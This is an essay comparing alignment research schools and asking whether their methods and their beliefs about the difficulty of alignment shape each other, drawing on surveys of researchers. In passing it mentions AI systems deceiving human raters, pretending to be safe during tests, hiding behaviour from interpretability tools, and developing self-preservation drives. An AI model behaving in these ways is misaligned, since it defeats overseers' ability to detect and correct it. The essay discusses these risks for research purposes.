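# Do Alignment Researchers' Methods and Their Beliefs About Difficulty Drive Each Other? Agent Foundations, Prosaic Alignment and Interpretability

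## The research schools and what it means to call alignment hard

AI alignment is the field that tries to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. It developed in the 2000s and 2010s out of the worry that a system more capable than its makers might pursue other goals, and that its makers might be unable to correct it. Some definitions of alignment are broader than others. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) poses the narrower problem of creating agents that behave as their user intends. An AI that helped its user commit fraud could meet the narrower definition but not the broader one.

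Researchers disagree about how to work on alignment and about how hard it is, and the two disagreements seem to be related. People who study mathematical theories of agency have tended to think the problem very hard, while people who run experiments on existing models have tended to think it more tractable. Researchers who expect a hard problem could be sensibly choosing deeper tools to match. More worryingly, researchers could be coming to see whatever problem their tools suit. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the groups do and what they mean by "hard".

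### What each school does

A research school is a group of researchers who share methods, standards of evidence and usually institutions. Three schools have shaped the argument over how hard alignment is.

Agent foundations research seeks mathematical and philosophical theories of agency, goals and reasoning before trying to align powerful AI. Its practitioners mostly look for definitions and prove theorems. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess in 1950, when he described the game as a search through a tree of possible moves. His description did not yield a strong program, because the full tree is far too large to search, but without it nobody could have explained why a practical shortcut ought to work.

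One of their problems concerns an agent that builds a successor smarter than itself. The parent cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do; if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. Suppose the parent acts only after proving that an action is safe, using a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers), and suppose the successor will follow the same rule in the same system. The parent would like to argue as follows:

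1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved the action safe.
2. Whatever our shared system proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The trouble is in step 2. Here φ means "this action is safe" and □φ means "the system proves φ". For each possible action, the parent needs to prove □φ → φ. But by Löb's theorem, which Levine (2026) sets out in this notation in *Math for AI safety*, if the system proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ. So the parent can vouch for the successor's safety proofs only where it could have proved the action safe by itself, which is the case-by-case checking it hoped to avoid. By the same theorem, a system that proved the rule for every sentence would prove every sentence, including the false ones. The parent can avoid this by building a successor with a strictly weaker proof system, but then the proof system gets weaker with each generation.

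Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle. Researchers have found partial solutions in toy models. In related work, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies an agent that must verify a proposed modification to itself, and derives its results from classical limits in computability theory. Löb's theorem also has constructive uses. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Let φ be "both cooperate". If φ is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate itself. The system can prove this implication, □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ.

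Prosaic alignment researchers assume that advanced AI will come from known machine-learning methods, and they try to align such systems, mostly by experiment. Their best-known product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes two answers to the same request, A and B, and a person picks the better one. Researchers use many such choices to train another network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. The scores imply a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))) that people prefer A to B, and researchers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Then they train the language model, by trial and error, to write answers that score well.

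The obvious weakness is that the language model learns to satisfy the reward model, which is only as good as the judgments behind it. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement by the leading AI company Anthropic, warns that a capable system may fool the people giving feedback, or that those people may be unable to give accurate feedback at all. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's variant of the method, AI systems supply much of the supervision. Prosaic alignment researchers spend most of their time training models, looking for bad behaviour, changing the training, and testing again.

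Interpretability research tries to understand what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a network into algorithms a person can follow. Anthropic reports finding a mechanism that seems to drive a good part of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it without further training. The mechanism uses attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. One head records, at each word, which word came just before. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text and the model reaches "Harry" again, a second head, called an induction head, uses those records to find "Potter" and makes it a more likely continuation.

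That falls far short of reading a model's intentions. Anthropic hopes such work will eventually let researchers review a network much as they would review code, and in particular detect a model that only pretends to be safe during tests.

### Origins and overlaps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that started the agent-foundations school and is most closely associated with it, was founded in 2000. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), its founders, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that the assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced Soares and Fallenstein's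 agenda in December 2014. abramdemski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported that MIRI had eliminated its agent-foundations team during a change of strategy.

Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI researchers on the FairBot theorem, named prosaic alignment in a November 2016 essay. He called a general AI "prosaic" if it could replicate human behaviour without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works, and he put the chance of people building one above 10%. He thought that nobody would know how to align prosaic AI if it arrived the next day, and his case for studying it did not rest on the problem being easy. He also thought that nobody should worry about the possibility that alignment was very easy, because researchers should then be able to solve it quickly.

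Some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano thought confidence in its infeasibility was unjustified, because such a claim has to rule out every possible approach and no existing argument was nearly rigorous enough to do that. He added that if prosaic alignment was infeasible, good evidence of this would be extremely valuable, because it would change researchers' priorities and strengthen the case for international coordination. Christiano therefore recommended prosaic work across a wide range of beliefs about difficulty. Optimism may help explain who does this work, but by his argument a fairly pessimistic person could choose it too.

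Interpretability developed largely around Chris Olah. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote up Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* while Olah was working with the Clarity team at OpenAI. Olah later moved to Anthropic, where colleagues extended earlier findings about circuits in vision models to small language models. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes mechanistic interpretability as probably the most broadly respected direction in the field, and Olah as its most widely respected researcher.

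Interpretability and prosaic alignment both deal with real networks, but they are separate groups that bet on different methods. Prosaic researchers can train a model to behave well without knowing how it produces its answers. Interpretability researchers study how the model works, and they can explain a circuit without improving the model's behaviour. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) makes the stronger claim that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment.

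Individual researchers are harder to classify than agendas. Christiano proved theorems with MIRI researchers and named prosaic alignment. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), which lists five practical problems about accidents in machine-learning systems. MIRI had its own machine-learning agenda, in which Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas. Levine invites mathematicians to work on Löb's theorem as well as the algebra of learned features and the geometry of training. The last two are theory about present-day networks and belong to neither agent foundations nor experimental work. Many other researchers design tests for dangerous capabilities, or build safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned. A comparison of "theorists" with "experimenters" leaves out or misclassifies many of these people.

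### How hard is "hard"?

How hard a task is depends on what counts as doing it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano describes MIRI's standard for success as guaranteeing that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. He himself wanted only to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them.

Yudkowsky sets a far lower bar in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, where he says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks practically all of the difficulty lies in getting the chance that the system kills everyone below near-certainty. His pessimism therefore doesn't come from perfectionism, which suggests that the dispute is not mainly about how the word "hard" is used.

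In 2023 Olah proposed a scale that gives researchers a common vocabulary for disagreeing about how hard alignment is. It runs from easy to impossible and has five labels, each an analogy that implies a different kind of effort. He also sketched a graph of how different camps might spread their credence along the scale. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reproduces the graph, and *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands it into a finer scale.

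| Level | What it would demand |
|---|---|
| Trivial | Competent use of training methods that already exist. |
| Steam engine | Sustained trial and error. Early boilers exploded, and engineers developed valves, inspections and eventually thermodynamics in response. This works only if failures are visible and people survive them. |
| Apollo | A very large, well-funded and coordinated programme, with high reliability before the attempt that matters. |
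| P versus NP | A conceptual breakthrough that money and staff cannot reliably buy. |
| Impossible | No technical work suffices, so the only safe course is not to build such systems. |

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook posed it in 1971, and it was still open when Olah drew his scale.

The scale tracks total effort at the easier end, but between Apollo and P versus NP it starts to track whether anyone knows what work to do. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a long essay from early 2026, reports AI models' estimates of the labour behind each label: 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for steam-engine safety, roughly three and a half million for the rocketry that led up to and through Apollo, and only 3,000 to 6,000 so far for P versus NP. These figures are very rough, and the comparison is uneven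 because the steam-engine estimate counts only safety work, while the Apollo estimate counts all of the relevant rocketry. Still, a small total for P versus NP seems plausible, since few people are able to work on it and hiring more would not obviously help.

This matters for the choice of method. Someone who puts alignment at the Apollo level wants more researchers, more money and better engineering. Someone who puts it at P versus NP may think most current work is irrelevant, however much of it there is. The essay estimates all alignment work to date at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years and places the problem's difficulty somewhere above steam engines and probably below Apollo. Someone who puts it at P versus NP would not accept that comparison.

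### Three quantities that people confuse

People discussing difficulty mix up three things. A difficulty belief is a person's credence about how hard it is, technically, to make advanced AI reliably pursue intended goals; Olah's scale is one way to express it. P(doom) is a person's overall probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, which also depends on politics, competition, misuse and how carefully companies apply what they know. Targeted difficulty is the difficulty level a research agenda is designed to handle, whether or not the researchers who designed it think that level is likely.

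Consider an invented researcher, Ingrid. She gives 70% to alignment being at the steam-engine level or easier, 25% to Apollo, and 5% to anything harder. She distrusts the companies, though, and thinks they may skip even simple precautions. So she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the problem is steam-engine or easier, 60% if it is Apollo, and 80% if it is harder. Her P(doom) is then

0.70 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.33.

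Ingrid works on detecting models that conceal their goals. She thinks this work will matter only if alignment difficulty reaches the Apollo level, and she chose it because plenty of colleagues already cover the easier cases. Her answer to a survey question about P(doom) would make her seem fairly alarmed. A reader of her papers would guess that she expects an Apollo-level problem, but when a friend asks how hard alignment is, she says "probably not that hard". If governments signed a treaty that halved the risk at every level of difficulty, her P(doom) would fall to about 17%, but her belief about difficulty and her research would not change.

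Real organisations also distinguish how likely a scenario is from how much research would help in it. Anthropic describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios and says that it finds a wide range of them plausible. It aims its research mainly at the intermediate ones because safety research is most likely to make a difference there, which doesn't imply that it considers them the most probable. Anyone who infers beliefs from agendas will therefore make mistakes, and these will tend to make belief and method look more closely tied than they are.

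### What could explain the pattern

The claim is that agent-foundations researchers assign more probability to the hard end of Olah's scale than prosaic researchers do. It implies little about interpretability researchers. At least five explanations could account for such a pattern, and several could be true at once.

Evidence helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is close to one for much tempting evidence. Suppose a theorist says, "I do theory because the problem is hard." She would say this if her belief had led her to theory, but she might well say the same if years of theory had shaped the belief and she had thought of the reason afterwards.

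Researchers' beliefs about how hard alignment is may drive their choice of methods. Someone who concludes that current techniques cannot scale has a reason to look for new foundations, and someone who expects ordinary engineering to succeed has a reason to do it. Good evidence would be a finding that people's beliefs before they chose a field predict which one they chose, or cases of people changing their work after changing their minds about difficulty. A randomized experiment that shifted people's beliefs about difficulty and then tracked their research choices would be even better evidence.

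Researchers' methods may instead shape their beliefs about difficulty. Experimenters who regularly see models improve after training may come to expect that this will continue, while theorists who keep meeting obstacles such as Löb's theorem may come to expect obstacles everywhere. Motivated reasoning could add to this, since people like to believe that the problem needs their kind of work. Strong evidence for this effect would be that newcomers with similar beliefs diverged after joining different schools for reasons unrelated to those beliefs, such as a vacancy or a supervisor's assignment.

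If both effects are real, they may reinforce each other. Someone who starts out slightly pessimistic may choose theory, grow more pessimistic through the work, and so become less likely to return to experiments. Such a loop would be supported by evidence of influence in both directions, along with a gap in pessimism between the schools that starts small and widens the longer people stay. A gap that is already full-sized when people start would count against it.

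A common cause could produce the pattern even if belief and method don't influence each other. Candidates include mathematical training, temperament, a shared mentor, and expectations about what kind of AI is coming. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein noted that most of the work of aligning real smarter-than-human systems could hardly begin without working designs for them. A researcher who expected those designs to need unknown ideas had little to experiment on, and also had grounds for thinking that essential theory was missing. If a common cause like these explains the pattern, the link between method and belief about difficulty should weaken or disappear among people with the same training or expectations, and changing only a person's belief about difficulty should not change their method.

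The remaining possibility is a selection effect, in which the pattern arises from who joins, stays or answers surveys, not from anyone changing their mind. Selection here means sorting by others or by circumstance, since choosing a school because of existing beliefs counts as belief driving method. MIRI's strategy update describes the institute as a place where people "share a loose set of intuitions" about the challenges ahead, and an employer that hires for shared intuitions will end up with staff who agree, whatever brought each of them to the subject. Departures can also create a pattern, because if theorists who grow hopeful leave for AI companies, those who remain will look gloomier every year even though their own views haven't changed. If selection explains the pattern, people should already differ when they arrive, their beliefs should change little afterwards, and the gap between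 schools should change size once researchers count those who left or never answered the survey.

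## What surveys show about differences between groups

The clearest survey evidence that pessimism about AI varies with where a researcher works dates from May 2021. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. Some later surveys had more respondents, but no recent survey separates the research schools, and several seem to have reached few or no agent-foundations researchers.

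### The 2021 comparison between institutions

Bensinger asked two questions about how likely the future was to turn out far less valuable than it might have been, either because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" (the research question) or because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" (the misalignment question). For the research question, he asked people to compare our future with that of a similar world that made an enormous effort, such as one where ten thousand top researchers worked on safety for 200 years before advanced AI arrived.

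Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives of OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI passed the questions on to colleagues. The median answers were 20% to the research question and 30% to the misalignment question, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. Bensinger later broke down the answers to the misalignment question by employer.

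| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Every stated affiliation except MIRI (22 people, including OpenAI) | 28% | 26% |
| No stated affiliation (17 people) | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone (44 people) | 40% | 30% |

MIRI's high average does not come from one or two extreme answers, even though only five people from MIRI responded. Their answers averaged 80%, so they add up to 400 percentage points. The two highest can contribute at most 200 of these, so the other three must contribute at least 200. The median is 70%, which leaves at least 130 points for the lowest two. Since neither of those can be above 70%, both must be at least 60%. All five MIRI respondents therefore answered 60% or higher, while at least half of the 22 people from other named organisations answered 26% or lower.

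Nonresponse at MIRI is a bigger worry. Bensinger sent the questions to 17 people there, so as many as 12 did not answer, though some of them may have answered without naming an employer. If those 12 would have averaged 28%, like people elsewhere, the mean for all 17 would have been about 43%, and the gap would have been much smaller. The gap would have disappeared only if the 12 had averaged about 6%, which seems unlikely.

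People who knew the field expected the direction of the result. One reader, who recorded predictions before seeing the answers, guessed too low overall but correctly predicted much higher numbers from MIRI. Bensinger had overestimated how widely other researchers shared his colleagues' worry. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI and four other organisations would assign more than 10% probability to a claim much like his research question. Among the technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations, 11 of 19 did so. He thought this partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but he also took it as a reason to doubt his original prediction.

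Neither question measures a belief about technical difficulty. The misalignment question is close to P(doom), since careless developers could also cause an AI system to fail to do what people intended. One respondent, who answered 26% to the research question and 66% to the misalignment question, gave three reasons for the difference: whoever builds the system may apply a good solution badly or not at all, aligned systems may always be somewhat less capable and so lose out to competition, or alignment may be impossible. The first reason has little to do with how hard the technical problem is. Another respondent answered 50% to the misalignment question but said that a narrower reading would lower the answer to about 15%.

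The research question seems closer to a measure of technical difficulty, but a low answer can reflect opposite beliefs. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible should give a low number because more research would not have helped, and so should someone who thinks it is easy, because they expect the research to get done. Bensinger allowed for the first case in his notes to respondents, where he explained that he asked both questions partly because some people might expect serious risk from misalignment even after a major research effort.

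Bensinger's 2021 survey gives fairly good evidence that respondents at MIRI thought a disastrous outcome from misaligned AI far more likely than respondents elsewhere did. It is weaker evidence about agent-foundations researchers, because Bensinger asked whether people did technical or strategy work but not which kind of technical work. MIRI was the home of agent foundations, but it had also published a machine-learning agenda. The survey provides no information about interpretability.

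The survey also cannot explain the gap. The five answers would have looked much the same whether pessimists had chosen MIRI, years at MIRI had made people pessimistic, or MIRI had hired people who already agreed, so they are little evidence for one explanation over another. Bensinger surveyed people only once, so the answers don't show what anyone believed before joining, and he didn't ask how long people had worked at their organizations.

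The numbers are also five years old, and they predate ChatGPT and the end of MIRI's agent-foundations team. Some prominent researchers on the experimental side now give estimates that would have stood out among OpenAI's answers in 2021. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That is a narrower outcome and a much shorter period than Bensinger asked about. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff of the leading AI companies in 2026, and the Czech technology site SMARTmania reported some of their estimates of the chance of extinction in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put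 it at about half. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% or more. Palisade warns that its interviewees are unrepresentative because it found them through its own contacts, and people with something to say were more likely to agree. These cases show that a person can do experimental work and be very worried, but not whether the 2021 gap has narrowed, since MIRI's staff may have become more worried too.

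### Why a survey nine months earlier had a median of 10%

Sam Clarke and colleagues surveyed a similar community in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 10%, and the mean was 23%. Answers to Bensinger's misalignment question had a median of 30% and a mean of 40%.

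Clarke and colleagues counted catastrophes from deliberate misuse and from wars that AI had made worse, as well as those from misaligned systems. Their survey produced a much lower probability, even though a broader category should get a higher one.

The number of respondents from MIRI explains only part of the difference. They made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, against 1 of 43 in the earlier one. Leaving out the five MIRI answers lowers Bensinger's mean from 40% to about 35%, which closes less than a third of the 17-point gap between the surveys. The 22 people who named another employer still had a median of 26%. Bensinger had expected his survey to come out more pessimistic than earlier public estimates, but he still found that median surprisingly high.

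The rest of the two samples also differed. Both surveys went to MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the groups at Oxford and Berkeley. Bensinger also included DeepMind, OpenAI and people who had recently left OpenAI. Clarke and colleagues included many smaller organisations, several concerned with policy or other catastrophic risks, and asked for people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. OpenAI's staff gave lower answers than most, so including them cannot have raised Bensinger's numbers. The 17 people who named no employer are more likely to have done so. They averaged 45%, and nobody outside the survey can tell how many of them worked at MIRI or had just left OpenAI.

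The surveys' wording may have mattered as much as who responded. Clarke and colleagues used the term "existential catastrophe" and defined it as extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Bensinger instead asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. He meant much the same thing, but his phrase sounds like a more likely outcome, and some people may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction alone. Bensinger set no threshold for "drastically". He later said that he would count losing 10% of humanity's potential, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for cases where very little of the potential remains. One respondent was unsure whether to count a future that was wonderful but could have been far better, and gave an answer between those the two readings implied.

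The surveys also differed in how people answered. Bensinger left a blank for a number, while Clarke and colleagues gave a list of options from 0.0001% up to 100%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. Such a list may suggest that small probabilities are normal, and respondents had to scroll past them to reach the large ones.

Finally, respondents knew that Bensinger was running the survey. He had decided to run it after arguing on a public forum that someone else's estimate of AI risk was too low, and he acknowledged that respondents who had followed the argument might have anchored on it or wanted to please him. MIRI staff do not seem to have been much more likely to respond than others, since they were about 15% of the people he wrote to and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. One of the researchers behind the 2020 survey thought that a combination of wording, chance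 and Bensinger's role probably explained the difference.

The surveys differed in all of these factors at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Medians from different surveys therefore should not be compared as if the groups had answered the same question. Comparisons within a survey are safer. MIRI's 80% and the 28% from other named employers came from the same wording and the same blank answer box, but the MIRI respondents were answering a colleague and the others were not, which may have widened the gap.

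Clarke and colleagues also collected some evidence on how respondents' views had changed. They described five ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and asked how likely each was, assuming such a catastrophe had occurred. In one scenario, "Superintelligence", a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. This was the classic worry of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for this scenario since their first year in the field.

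The drop could reflect the arrival of newer scenarios rather than people moving away from MIRI's picture as they gain experience. The probabilities for the different scenarios have to add up to 100%, so anyone who started taking other scenarios more seriously had to lower this one, even if they thought it no less plausible than before. Most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Clarke and colleagues did not report the changes by school, and they could not survey people who had left the field. Respondents were also very unsure of their scenario estimates, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random choice) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

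### Recent surveys of the alignment field

In early 2024 AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment research programme, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and published the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The researchers were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, followed by various prosaic approaches, plans to have AI systems do the alignment research, and lastly theoretical work. Most didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

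A preference for experimental work did not come with confidence that the work would be enough, at least across the sample as a whole. This weakens the simple explanation that people favour experiments because they expect alignment to be easy. AE Studio also found that respondents were more optimistic about making significant progress before AGI than they thought their colleagues were, which suggests that researchers overestimate each other's pessimism.

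However, theory's low ranking comes from a sample that may have included few people who work on it. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The respondents who named an employer came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research, METR and some twenty other organisations, but not MIRI. AE Studio also had a stake in the interpretation, since it pursues neglected approaches. It took researchers' doubts about current work as support for funding more such approaches.

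AE Studio's analysts looked for links between research preferences and temperament, one of the possible common causes. People who discount the future more steeply, preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later, were slightly more favourable to theoretical work. The analysts suggested that such people may feel less urgency about alignment and so have more patience for impractical research. The correlation was 0.19, so differences in discounting account for less than 4% of the variation in support for theory. It was also one of a great many relationships the analysts could have tested. In a separate exercise, a statistical model predicted researchers' positions on alignment questions from their personality and moral outlook better than chance. Both results are compatible with temperament playing some role, but neither connects it to beliefs about difficulty.

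AE Studio made its anonymised data public, so an outsider could check whether people who favour theory are more pessimistic about the field's prospects. AE Studio's report does not include this comparison. Even a careful comparison would be limited, because finding a research direction promising is different from working on it.

McLean's interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) have the same gap. He spoke to 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and approached some members of MIRI's team, but none was available. McLean considered their absence especially unfortunate because many of his interviewees criticised MIRI. One of the most common complaints about the safety movement's past was that it had relied too much on theoretical argument, and almost nobody in the sample could respond for the theoretical school.

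In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of work on existential risk, polled attendees and published 59 sets of answers. The median estimate of the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). The organisers did not break the answers down by employer or kind of research.

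Two researchers objected to the guest list. One of them, Jan Kulveit, argued that the organisers had picked people partly because they already shared a cluster of ideas, given them memos by people central to that cluster, and then presented their answers as the view of leaders in AI safety. He guessed that the cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He objected mainly to the finding that attendees wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, because some of the memos had argued for such work. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the answers showed a wide range of views.

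Richard Ngo's criticism is more relevant to differences between schools. He named five groups that he thought the summit's central cluster did not cover, including MIRI and its sympathisers, academic machine-learning researchers, and people with Anthropic's outlook. He also doubted that everyone at such a large event was a leader. One attendee thought that two or three of the five groups were decently represented. If few people from MIRI's circle attended, the poll's median leaves out many of the most pessimistic people in the field, and its spread understates how much the field disagrees. Adding five people from MIRI to the 59 respondents would barely move the median. The bigger problem is that the poll gives no way to compare people from MIRI with anyone else.

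### Surveys of AI researchers more widely

Surveys of the whole AI profession are much larger, but they mostly compare people who worry about AI with people who don't. AI Impacts ran one in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. SMARTmania reported that 1,489 people answered a question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with a mean answer of 18% and a median of 10%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers lay between 1% and 25%. At the summit, the middle half began at 14%. Some gap is bound to exist, because people who think the risk is negligible have little reason to make a career of reducing it. Similar sorting could affect each school within alignment.

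*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the study that comes closest to connecting beliefs with intellectual background. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and analysed answers from 111. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages below are for the statements on which the professional groups differed most clearly.

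| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The column for safety researchers is probably based on only seven people's ratings. Field gives safety researchers' share as 9%, and his percentages for the professions fit a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that one of the eight did not rate the statements. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study. Differences as large as 1.6 versus 3.3 are still likely to be real,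 but the column cannot represent safety researchers in general.

The bottom row is relevant to another possible common cause, the expectation that AGI will need unknown ideas. In Field's sample, safety researchers were the most worried profession and also the most inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI. Their worry therefore did not come from expecting AGI to need a new paradigm.

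Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, and found that those more familiar with ideas from alignment theory tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. The most worried participants were slightly less familiar with concepts from empirical machine learning. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the alignment literature. But concern could just as well lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

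He did run a small test of this. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. None had a clear effect on people's beliefs, which suggests that these beliefs are fairly stable when people read a single argument. But a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for years in a research school, so the result is little evidence of whether long exposure changes minds.

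Field describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool expect future systems to have no goals of their own, while people who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge. He relates this to machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which reasons from existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which reasons about the limit of very advanced ones. Steinhardt's distinction is close to the one between prosaic alignment and agent foundations, but Field's worldviews don't divide researchers that way. A prosaic researcher who trains models not to seek power and a theorist who proves theorems about power-seeking would both hold the "agent" view, though they could still disagree widely about how hard such systems are to align.

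### Polls in which people mean different things by "alignment"

The newest polls come from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for animals and possible digital minds as well as for people. In mid-2026 it put 14 statements to a panel of researchers, then put the same statements and one more to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* lists 14 panellists, though an early announcement mentioned 15. Forum readers cast 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement.

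One statement was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. Of the forum voters, 84% agreed. The panel was split, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. With 14 people, the standard error is about 0.7, so the panel's average is not statistically distinguishable from zero. One panellist thought that, with reasonable precautions, models would not be especially good at defeating such tools, while another expected an arms race. CaML did not group the answers by field, so they do not show whether interpretability researchers trusted the tools more than others did.

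The panel would have been a poor basis for such a comparison anyway. Howie Lempel pointed out that about five of the 14 members worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two others were mainly concerned with suffering. He doubted that anyone would describe close to half of core alignment researchers that way. CaML accepted the criticism and said it would make the panel's leanings clear at the top of its report. Vasco Grilo declined to vote in CaML's second round of polls because he found the statements too vague. He said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he defined the terms.

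A comment by Dawn Drescher, one of the panellists, suggests that vague wording could make comparisons between schools especially unreliable. Drescher was commenting on the first round of polls, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026). In Drescher's experience, people interested in decision theory and agent foundations usually mean something very sophisticated by AI alignment, while others usually mean that an AI tries to act like a well-intentioned person. Drescher thought the sophisticated version good but very hard to achieve, and the ordinary version potentially dangerous. Tidmarsh replied that the polls deliberately left "robust alignment" vague so that people's answers would incorporate their views about how hard alignment is.

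That may suit a poll meant to start a discussion. But an agent-foundations researcher and a prosaic researcher could vote in opposite directions while agreeing about how hard each version of alignment would be to achieve. Different definitions probably don't explain all the disagreement, given how low Yudkowsky sets the bar for success. To find out how much they explain, a survey would have to describe one outcome in detail, ask members of each school to place it on a scale such as Olah's, and record what kind of research each person does, which none of these surveys did.

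## Where the disagreement lies when the argument is broken into steps

A single probability of catastrophe doesn't show which part of the argument a person doubts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each. Open Philanthropy asked about a dozen other people to do the same. Their answers help separate beliefs about technical difficulty from beliefs about the other things that would have to go wrong.

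### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith asked how likely certain AI systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

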